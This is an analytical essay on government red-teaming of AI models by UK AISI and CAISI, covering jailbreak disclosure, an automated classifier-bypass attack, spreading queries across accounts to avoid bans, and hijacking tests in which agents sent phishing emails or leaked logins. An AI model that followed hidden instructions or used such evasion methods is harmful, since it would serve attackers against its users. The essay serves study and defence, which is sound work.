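UK AISI has given much more detail about its incident, including its own mistakes, than about its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. Its statement on that work, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same. In 2024 the two institutes published compliance rates for a named model. A year later they had much deeper access but published no figures from it about either company's safeguards.

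UK AISI has continued to publish results on the hacking abilities of named models. Its results on safeguards are harder to attribute to specific models. OpenAI reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in its own system card.

In 2024, UK AISI wrote that outside testers' independence gives them legitimacy, partly because they can choose which risks to examine. It also wanted to be a "constructive partner" to developers. These aims conflict when a test goes badly for a company. The company benefits most from a private report and time to fix the safeguards, but its customers would like to know how weak the safeguards were and whether the fixes worked.

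The companies' posts are probably accurate in what they report. The institutes directed readers to them, and a false claim would have been risky because government staff knew the facts. Both companies also admitted some embarrassing flaws. The more likely problem is that the posts are selective, because almost every weakness they describe comes with a repair or an improvement. There may have been other weaknesses that the companies could not fix or decided not to mention. This doubt applies less to the testing itself than to the posts, since a company that wants secure products has good reason to learn about their weaknesses in private.

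The institutes also depend on the companies for access to new models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that UK AISI would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted an American review to come first, "because they're American companies". British access can therefore also depend on the American government.

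UK AISI continued some work on OpenAI's models. Three days after those reports, it published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release at the start of the month. But the gains of 2025 came largely from early access. Testers who receive a model only after its release can still find jailbreaks, but by then the safeguards are harder to redesign and the public may already be using the jailbreaks.

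## Disclosing and publishing attacks found with public money

UK AISI's private reports led OpenAI and Anthropic to repair their safeguards in 2025, but other companies and the public learned little from them. A government red team with a working attack can tell the developer, tell other governments, publish the finding, or publish the method. It can take these steps one after another, but it cannot withdraw an attack once it is public.

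### Whom to tell

If a red team finds a universal jailbreak for one company's chatbot and tells only the developer, the developer can work on a fix before criminals hear of the weakness. The British team usually does this. Davies told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problem and then report back. But other companies' models may share the weakness, as happened with the hijacking attacks in the public competitions, and their developers will not know to look for it.

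Other governments can use the information to prepare for misuse, but they may also act on it in ways that alarm developers. The American government reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for hacking (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). A company that fears such a reaction has less reason to give a government red team access to its models.

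Publishing the finding without the method would let customers compare products, but it would also show attackers which product to try first. Publishing the method lets other researchers check the claim and other companies test their own defences, but attackers could use it before those companies fix any weaknesses.

UK AISI gives two purposes for its attacks on companies' safeguards: helping governments understand the risks of AI and helping developers secure their systems. It could do both without publishing the attacks, but one reason to publish is that outsiders otherwise have little information. Davies has said that outsiders find it hard to follow the state of jailbreaking because the evidence is scattered across system cards, academic papers and social media posts.

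### The proposal to borrow from software security

Software companies and security researchers settled a similar problem decades ago. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, which gets a limited time to fix it, usually a few months, before the researcher publishes. *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains how organisations can receive such reports. It recommends a dedicated email address or web form, so that a report reaches someone who can fix the flaw. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay people for the flaws they find.

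In their September 2025 post *From bugs to bypasses*, UK AISI and the NCSC considered how far this system could work for jailbreaks. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they suggested principles for "safeguard bypass bounty programmes" and "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes". The principles drew partly on UK AISI's experience of judging the 2025 hijacking competition.

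Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main ones. A developer should

- define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as a success;
- review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders; and
- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID.

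The post also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. It left open several large questions, including how to reward participants, how to judge a jailbreak's severity without knowing where a customer will use the model, and how public the programmes should be.

The comparison with software is weakest on repairs. If a programmer forgot to protect one page of a website with a password, adding the check fixes the flaw. Jailbreaks seldom have such a definite fix. If the homework company trained its tutor to refuse stories about wizards at blackboards, a pupil could ask for one about a pirate with a slate. Software researchers can publish once the company has repaired the flaw, but an AI developer may never be able to say that it has closed off a type of jailbreak, so waiting for a repair could keep the research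 secret indefinitely.

When a company fixes a model that it runs itself, every user gets the fix at once, whereas owners of ordinary software may put off an update for years. Developers of open-weight models don't have this advantage.

A software flaw also tends to affect only one product, while a universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, therefore treats universal jailbreaks as a problem of coordination between companies. The British proposal raised this too, but only as a question for further research.

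### How companies receive reports

Few companies were ready for such a system. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed. Someone who reported a jailbreak under these terms might have no right to warn a government or another company with the same weakness.

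Google left jailbreaks out of its programme, saying that fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if fixes take a long time, that doesn't justify having nowhere to send a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. The following summer FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, tested leading models from four companies and found xAI's Grok 4.5 the easiest to jailbreak.

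UK AISI's own staff can avoid most of these obstacles because they deal with the companies directly, but researchers with public grants cannot. A researcher whose grant required them to share results, as the Systemic Safety Grants did, could hardly sign either company's non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic has since opened a more permissive channel for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, and Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Reporters can tell other affected companies and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar terms for other dangerous subjects, with an explicit right to inform governments. Eventually, they want an independent clearing house that would warn every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. It would be based on CERT/CC, an American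 centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

### The attack of February 2026

UK AISI soon had to decide how to release a powerful attack of its own. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes a fully automated method that found universal jailbreaks for the classifiers Anthropic and OpenAI used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse.

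The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers had resisted human attackers much better. In a public challenge with rewards of up to $15,000, participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking it and found only one fully universal jailbreak.

The low prices are misleading because they cover the queries but not the months the institute's researchers spent developing the attack. The researchers also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The attack triggers many warnings, which would probably get an ordinary account banned. It also needed a human-written jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals, although that is much easier than defeating the classifiers. According to AISI's announcement, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading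 AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help.

The institute told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it on 17 February. Both reproduced it and developed countermeasures, which they were still testing with the institute when the paper came out. Researchers who find software vulnerabilities normally wait for a fix, or at least a few months, before publishing.

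Davies and colleagues published an outline of the method but withheld the code, the jailbreaks they had used against the two companies, and the refinements that made the attack faster and more reliable. The one jailbreak they printed worked on a much simpler classifier that they had set up for testing. To check that readers could not easily build the attack from the outline, they watched experienced engineers try, and concluded that building it would take substantial further research.

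They also named the two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Two months earlier, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had withheld the names of the systems its experts had jailbroken. They may have named the companies this time because both had cooperated, as each confirmed the paper's claim that the attack was the first of its kind against that company's classifier.

### Monitoring across many interactions

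Davies and colleagues' main lesson for defenders is to judge exchanges together, not only one at a time. Similarly, one declined card payment means little to a bank, but thousands of small declined payments in an hour suggest that a thief is testing stolen card numbers. The institute recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions, in addition to classifiers that check single ones.

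This is harder when the attacker uses many accounts. Suppose one query in ten sets off a warning and the company bans an account after 100 warnings (both numbers are invented). The 660,000 queries would produce 66,000 warnings and use up 660 accounts. The company could stop the attack early if it noticed the connection between the first few accounts, but if it treated each account as a separate customer, the attacker would finish even though all 660 were banned.

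*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of attempts to copy a model by training another on its answers, supports the institute's recommendation but gives reasons to doubt that companies can yet carry it out in time. It suggests that existing systems of this kind probably detect attacks only after they happen. Attackers also reportedly spread their queries over accounts in different places. A company that detected an attack late could still ban the accounts and study the attack, but by then the attacker might have a working jailbreak to use or sell.

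### The institutes' jailbreaks in later research

An attack can remain useful to researchers after the developer has dealt with it. In May 2026 Anthropic published *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used jailbreaks from both institutes' red teams to measure how much worse a model performs when jailbroken. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax". For example, a model reading a question in cipher may make mistakes that it would not make in plain English.

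The study covered 28 jailbreaks. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty and seven from published work or social media. Five came from the two institutes, which the paper's catalogue calls red-teaming organisations, and the last was the attack of February 2026. Zhu and colleagues thank both institutes but do not say which supplied each of the five. The catalogue describes each jailbreak in about a line and leaves out the full text.

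They applied the jailbreaks to harmless biology questions from five multiple-choice tests and compared the models' scores with their normal scores. They tried ten styles of prompt and counted the best result, because an attacker would look for the most effective way to ask. If a model normally answered 80 questions correctly but only 60 under a jailbreak, it had lost 25% of its performance.

The loss was smaller for more capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed the most time to reason. Opus 4.6 lost 2% under the institute's automated attack. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case should not assume that jailbroken models give poor answers. The example by Clymer and colleagues already avoids that assumption, because it includes grading the jailbroken models' answers.

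The result may not hold for every kind of misuse. Zhu and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and used harmless questions in place of harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past the company's classifiers. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals acted as an agent on a longer task, and some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. Still, the main result is more credible because Anthropic had little to gain from finding that its jailbroken models work well.

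### Whether the institute should have published

Davies and colleagues give three reasons for publishing:

- No single patch can remove the weakness, which classifiers have in general, so defenders well beyond the AI companies need to know of it.
- The central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring something similar.
- The defensive lesson is worth more to defenders than the paper is to attackers.

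The first reason is the strongest. If the institute had waited for a complete repair, it might never have published. It could have warned the largest developers privately, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But a private warning would not have reached smaller companies that protect their products with classifiers.

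The second reason is harder to reconcile with the months of work and the engineers' difficulties. If attackers were close to the same idea, publishing it did little harm, but withholding the details may not delay them for long. If they were far from it, the paper gave them a useful start. Both can be partly true, because an idea may be easy to think of but hard to make work, in which case the institute published the easier part.

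The attackers most likely to benefit are skilled people who could build the tool and sell its results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Such a group would find it much easier to use a simple jailbreak on a poorly defended model than to spend months reconstructing this attack.

As for the third reason, the institute could have recommended batch-level monitoring without outlining the method, though other companies would then have had to trust its claim about the danger. The paper has at least spread the recommendation, since the study of model copying cites it in calling for such monitoring. The release was fairly careful by the standards that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for bounty programmes. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or after a reasonable delay, while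 keeping harmful answers and full prompts secret.

Anthropic's study suggests that the institute was right about how hard the flaw is to fix. Zhu and colleagues ran the attack themselves and checked the results with the company's latest biology classifier. On the three models that the classifiers protect, 92% to 100% of the harmful exchanges got through. The study tested only the classifier, so monitoring across accounts might have caught a real attacker. Neither company appears to have published a test of whether it would.

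## CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Anyone can download most leading Chinese models, so CAISI can attack them without asking their developers and publish what it finds without risking its access. Since September 2025 it has reported how easily it jailbroke and hijacked named Chinese models, whereas its findings on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards reached the public mainly through those two companies. The reports are good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but poor evidence that American models in general resist attacks better than Chinese ones. CAISI took its American models from only two companies and, in 2026 at least, tested them with filters that the Chinese models lacked.

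### The DeepSeek evaluation

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI started with DeepSeek, whose downloads had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, the centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. The 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability, included public tests and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

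For the jailbreaking test, CAISI gave the models "overtly malicious" requests, applied a common jailbreaking technique, and measured the share of requests to which each model responded. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94%, and the American reference models responded to 8%. Because the requests had an obvious harmful purpose, CAISI avoided most arguments about what a developer had meant its model to refuse.

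Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported slightly different figures. DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other forbidden uses in 95% to 100% of tests, and the American models did so in 5% to 12%. These figures probably come from a separate count, since 94% falls just outside the DeepSeek range. Neither set of figures measures whether the answers were correct.

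The hijacking test built on the AgentDojo exercise and also used a simulated environment. Agents running on R1-0528 followed malicious instructions 12 times as often, on average, as those on the American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, or gave away the user's login details.

A ratio of 12 can describe very different risks. If attackers succeed against the American agents 1% of the time, they succeed against DeepSeek's 12% of the time, but if the American rate is 5%, DeepSeek's is 60%. The ratio is also unstable when the smaller rate is close to zero. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, so no ratio can be calculated. If the American model had produced them in one of 200 attempts,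 the ratio would have been 96. Giving both rates is more informative, as when Ticong reported that R1 tried to send two-factor authentication codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

### The GLM-5.2 assessment

Two later reports had no jailbreaking or hijacking results. In December 2025 CAISI assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for ability, political censorship and popularity. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models.

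CAISI returned to safeguards with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released on 16 June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre judged that this was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. (The cover has the date 8 July, but the text cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it later.) The security results were mixed:

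| Test | How CAISI ran it | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, asked plainly and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them either way |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Asked plainly and with public jailbreaks | Answered more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones |
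| Hijacking with public attacks | Best of 31 attacks for each type of scenario | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with adaptive attacks | Automated search for attacks suited to each model | Resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American closed ones |

The 30 hacking requests covered planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and evading defences. Defenders need much of the same knowledge, so CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each request. It then chose the most effective jailbreak separately for each model. This is fairer than using a single jailbreak, which might happen to work better on one model, and closer to what an attacker would do.

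Thirty requests is a small sample, though. A model that complied with three of them would score 10%, but its true rate on similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. A test of this size can reveal a gap as wide as the one between 94% and 8%, but it can't reliably rank two well-defended models.

CAISI scored the answers for compliance and for detail. A grading model decided whether each answer fully complied, and the detail score was the percentage of the question's relevant keywords that the answer contained. For example, a long answer that begins "Certainly" but contains only one of ten keywords might count as compliant, but its detail score would be 10%.

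Even the best jailbreak tended to lower the detail of GLM-5.2's answers to the hacking requests, and jailbreaks often did the same in biology. This may be the "jailbreak tax" that Anthropic's researchers had measured in their own models. But GLM-5.2 refused most of the hacking requests anyway, and a polite refusal that discusses the subject and suggests something safer can contain several keywords. A jailbreak that provoked a blunter refusal would therefore lower the detail score without reducing the model's abilities. CAISI's scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't measure accuracy.

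The results were very different on the exploit tasks, which GLM-5.2 never refused. An *exploit* uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner would not allow, such as running an intruder's code. CAISI gave the models known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it.

The most likely reason is that the 30 requests stated a malicious purpose and the exploit tasks did not. Security engineers also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious, so Z.ai may never have meant the model to refuse such work. In that case an attacker can get help without a jailbreak by not mentioning a crime. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar result for a newer Moonshot model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits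 or attack a simulated company network, and in one of ten attempts it completed all 32 steps of the network attack.

CAISI's hijacking benchmark, HijackEval, puts an agent in a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The public attacks tried to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks, with instructions hidden in an email, a calendar entry or a document. For each model and each of the 12 combinations of task and hiding place, CAISI picked the best of the 31 attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success rate on another. The best of many attacks often does well partly by luck, so measuring it on the scenarios used to pick it would tend to overstate its success rate. CAISI does not describe the same precaution for the 30 jailbreaks. Leaving it out would make a model look easier to jailbreak, so it can't explain why GLM-5.2 did well.

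None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but the AgentDojo exercise had shown that resistance to known attacks is weak evidence of robustness by itself. In the adaptive test, CAISI's automated system searched for attacks suited to each model, and the centre tracked how the best attack's success rate rose with more attempts. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models. The test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, so CAISI was right to call GLM-5.2 only "probably more robust".

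### Bare models and guarded products

For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. It used the Claude and GPT models through cloud services and, in the security tests, left on the filters that public users get. The security scores therefore reflect model-level safeguards for all the models, but system-level safeguards only for the American ones.

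Suppose two companies train their models identically, and each model complies with 40% of jailbroken requests. If one company adds a filter that blocks nine out of ten harmful answers, its product complies with 4%. Someone who saw only the 4% and 40% figures might conclude that this company had trained its model far better.

It is less clear how much filters affected the DeepSeek evaluation. CAISI must have used GPT-5 and Opus 4 through a hosted service, probably with at least some filters on, because their developers keep the parameters private. A filter that blocked about 91% of harmful answers would reduce a compliance rate of 94% to 8%. Ticong wrote that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their parameters, but this cannot be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4.

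CAISI said it treated the models unequally in 2026 to match how people would use them. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filter with it, while an ordinary Claude customer can't switch off Anthropic's filters. But people can also use Chinese models through the developers' own services or other hosting companies, and CAISI warned that tests of those might give different results, especially for safeguards. People who host a model themselves can also add their own filters. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that users can even adapt open-weight models themselves for new purposes. Huawei and Zhejiang University, for example, made a version of R1 that, according to Huawei, blocks nearly all common threats.

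CAISI switched off the American models' filters when it tested ability, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. Without filters, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on the exploit benchmark, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the American models' filters when they compared them with Kimi K3. This is reasonable, but the ability and safeguard scores do not describe the same product. The public version of GPT-5.5 has filters that may interrupt exploit work, so a reader who combined the two scores would overrate what a customer gets.

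Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can also remove its refusals. CAISI acknowledged this, noting that its scores measure only how easy misuse is through prompting. GLM-5.2's refusal of most malicious hacking requests may stop a casual user, but it gives little protection against someone who can alter the model or who downloads an altered copy. The same is true of gpt-oss.

Hijacking differs from jailbreaking because the victim is the person running the agent. A company that hosts its own email agent has no reason to remove the agent's resistance to hijackers, so it would get roughly the resistance CAISI measured in the downloaded model.

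### Which conclusions survive

Despite these objections, other tests support CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak. Cisco had already reported a 100% attack success rate against R1 on HarmBench questions in early 2025. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested the later V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service, including any filters DeepSeek applies there. V4 Pro refused every harmful request when asked directly, but three different attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, including chemical and biological weapons. One of the attacks was a public jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, that worked on V4 Pro unchanged.

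The exact rates depend heavily on the attacks and on the version of the model. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests, reports an attack success rate under jailbreaking of 9.6% for V3.2 and 45.3% for its variant V3.2-Speciale. The 9.6% is less reassuring because a published jailbreak for V3.2 also defeated its successor.

The hijacking gap between DeepSeek's models and those of OpenAI and Anthropic probably holds up as well. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the organisers asked companies to switch off their filters, and attacks still succeeded notably less often against Claude and GPT models than against models from other families, including DeepSeek V3.1. Filters therefore cannot fully explain the gap, although it may not extend to every kind of hijacking. In tests described in *Beyond Direct Access* (2026), attacks on the resources that agents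 use succeeded 89.6% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 84.1% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The evidence does not support a general ranking of American models above Chinese ones. CAISI's American reference models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models were the most robust of those that Timm and colleagues tested. If CAISI had used Grok and Gemini for comparison, the gap between American and Chinese models would probably have been much smaller. In the hijacking competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Moonshot's Kimi K2.

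The fairest comparison would be between open-weight models. The DeepSeek evaluation included gpt-oss, but NIST announced only a combined figure for the American models. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% covers all four, gpt-oss resisted jailbreaks about as well as the hosted models, and OpenAI's training must account for much of the gap. But Hartford claims in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the larger gpt-oss model is "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though he gives no test results. The GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't help settle this, because CAISI appears to have left American open-weight models out of its security tests.

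### Advice for buyers or a trade weapon

CAISI presents its comparisons partly as a service to customers. In its account of the hijacking competition, CAISI wrote that such tests can inform users about the risks of models they might adopt for agents. This is a good argument when the buyer is the one who would be harmed. A company choosing a model to read its customers' emails needs to know how easily a stranger could hijack it, and few companies could run HijackEval's adaptive attacks themselves. According to Daily Security Review, the DeepSeek report urged buyers to favour models that resist manipulation and to add their own protections against misuse. The researchers also called their findings preliminary.

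Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman from Illinois, who hoped CAISI's report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said the report confirmed old warnings about Chinese models. "It's like Huawei on steroids," he added, referring to the Chinese telecoms equipment maker.

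Eric Hartford, a developer who makes AI models without refusals, sees the report as industrial policy and called it "a political hit piece disguised as science". He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this to lower spending on safety training. He objects that outsiders can't reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks, and that CAISI left out older American models and open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama. He also points out that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware, and that a model running on someone's own computer doesn't send their data to China.

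Private benchmarks do prevent independent checks, but secrecy also keeps the tests useful, as it does for the competition data. Hartford suggests that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but gpt-oss was among them. Still, one American open-weight model is a small sample, and Cisco had included Llama in its own comparison months earlier, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. The absence of backdoors eases concern about spying by DeepSeek but doesn't address the hijacking results, since anyone who can get text in front of the agent can try to hijack it.

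The best evidence for Hartford's view comes from the government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the results as a test of American AI against "adversary AI" and said they proved that "American AI dominates". He also called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", a much broader claim than a comparison with one Chinese company could support. NIST's list of CAISI's duties also includes assessing how widely foreign systems are adopted and the state of international competition.

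But CAISI has also published results that help Chinese developers. In September 2025 it reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less to run than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance, but seven months later it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had also committed in advance to its full set of ability tests, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. Z.ai had published no security results for GLM-5.2, and CAISI's assessment included some that were favourable to the company.

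Trade rivalry therefore seems to have influenced which companies CAISI examined and how politicians presented the results more than it influenced the measurements. The choice of companies still matters, because buyers choosing between Grok and GPT would benefit from the same tests. CAISI has had agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI since May 2026, but it does not appear to have published a comparable report on either company's safeguards, and it has since reportedly stopped publishing its research.

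## White House control of CAISI's testing and publications

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about five weeks after the press reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing such assessments. The halt was evidently incomplete, but it was one of several steps by which White House officials took control of the centre during 2026. The public could see when a web page disappeared or a report came out, but nearly everything known about who gave the orders, and why, comes from reporters' anonymous sources.

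### From the April resignation to the June halt

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A Wall Street Journal article of 10 June, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that some unnamed officials blamed his removal on the administration's feud with Anthropic. This explanation is plausible, since the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk a month before the removal.

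At about the same time, according to an unnamed senior Commerce official, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information quoted the Commerce official in October, and Reuters relayed the account in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If this account is true, the White House was helping to run CAISI well before the halt. However, the source works for Commerce and might prefer to describe a White House takeover as an invitation.

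CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website later that month, without explanation. Unnamed sources told the Journal that White House officials had ordered its removal while they completed an executive order on AI. There is no sign that the agreements ended.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It called for a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyber-attacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats but did not mention CAISI.

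Cairncross and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect, also according to unnamed sources. These sources said the centre was still testing models and working with other agencies. In July, two more unnamed sources told Transformer the same.

However, the tests had little effect on policy. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI appears to have tested the model concerned only days before it went offline. The centre's new head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among the president's advisers and business leaders, in which CAISI's findings had little influence.

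### What CAISI published after the halt

At least three publications connected with the centre appeared between June and December:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese open-weight model |
| Between August and 29 October | Findings on GLM-5.3's hacking abilities | A Chinese open-weight model |
| October | DualChem, released by Scale AI | Chemistry questions for testing models |

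NIST (2026) gives 17 July as the release date of the GLM-5.2 report, so it was not an old document that someone forgot to withdraw. The evidence for GLM-5.3 is second-hand. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that NIST had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks, about four months behind the leading American systems. Z.ai launched the model in August, so NIST must have reached that judgement after the halt began. The centre also published a joint assessment with UK AISI in 2026 of another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.

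The halt may have applied only to American models. That would explain the July report, but such a halt would have changed little, because the main assessments CAISI had published over the previous year were also of Chinese models. More likely, though no official has confirmed it, CAISI lost the right to publish on its own authority, and White House officials approved some reports. Those on Chinese models would have been the easiest to approve, since Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the centre to publish them.

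In the November article carried by ABC News, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This is too broad if it refers to the whole period since June, but it may be correct for American models or for the weeks after the GLM-5.3 findings. The Associated Press also reported that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of "certain AI systems" had stopped, which suggests a partial halt. CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment of any American company's new model between June and early December.

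### The testing framework and the move to the White House

An unnamed White House official said in early August that the administration had finished the testing framework by its deadline. Before a model's wider release, the tests measure its ability to attack computer systems, and companies can refuse to take part. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework's text. Outsiders therefore could not tell what result would count as dangerous or what the government would do about it.

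Officials had described the publication halt as lasting while the administration carried out the executive order. Completing the framework removed much of that justification, unless other parts of the order remained unfinished. But no reports on American models followed.

By November the centre had also lost Burns's successor, who resigned after a few months. This was presumably Fall.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) names three other members: the Pentagon's under secretary for research, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them is from the Commerce Department, though the list may be incomplete.

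On 12 October, CNA relayed The Information's report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the move. Four weeks later, two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts may describe the same three people, so it is unclear whether the whole staff now answers to the White House. The centre formally remains part of the Commerce Department.

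After a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the companies have since pledged to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 to do some of the checking, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report of 4 December. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and judge whether they are keeping to the voluntary accord they signed in September. The auditors may be competent, but they will be working for the companies they examine.

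### Who wanted control, and why

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model testing to give more weight to security. Their case is reasonable, because if a new model can break into banks or power companies, the officials who defend those networks need to know before its release, and CAISI cannot order anyone to act on its findings. But CAISI could send those officials every result and still be free to publish all of them.

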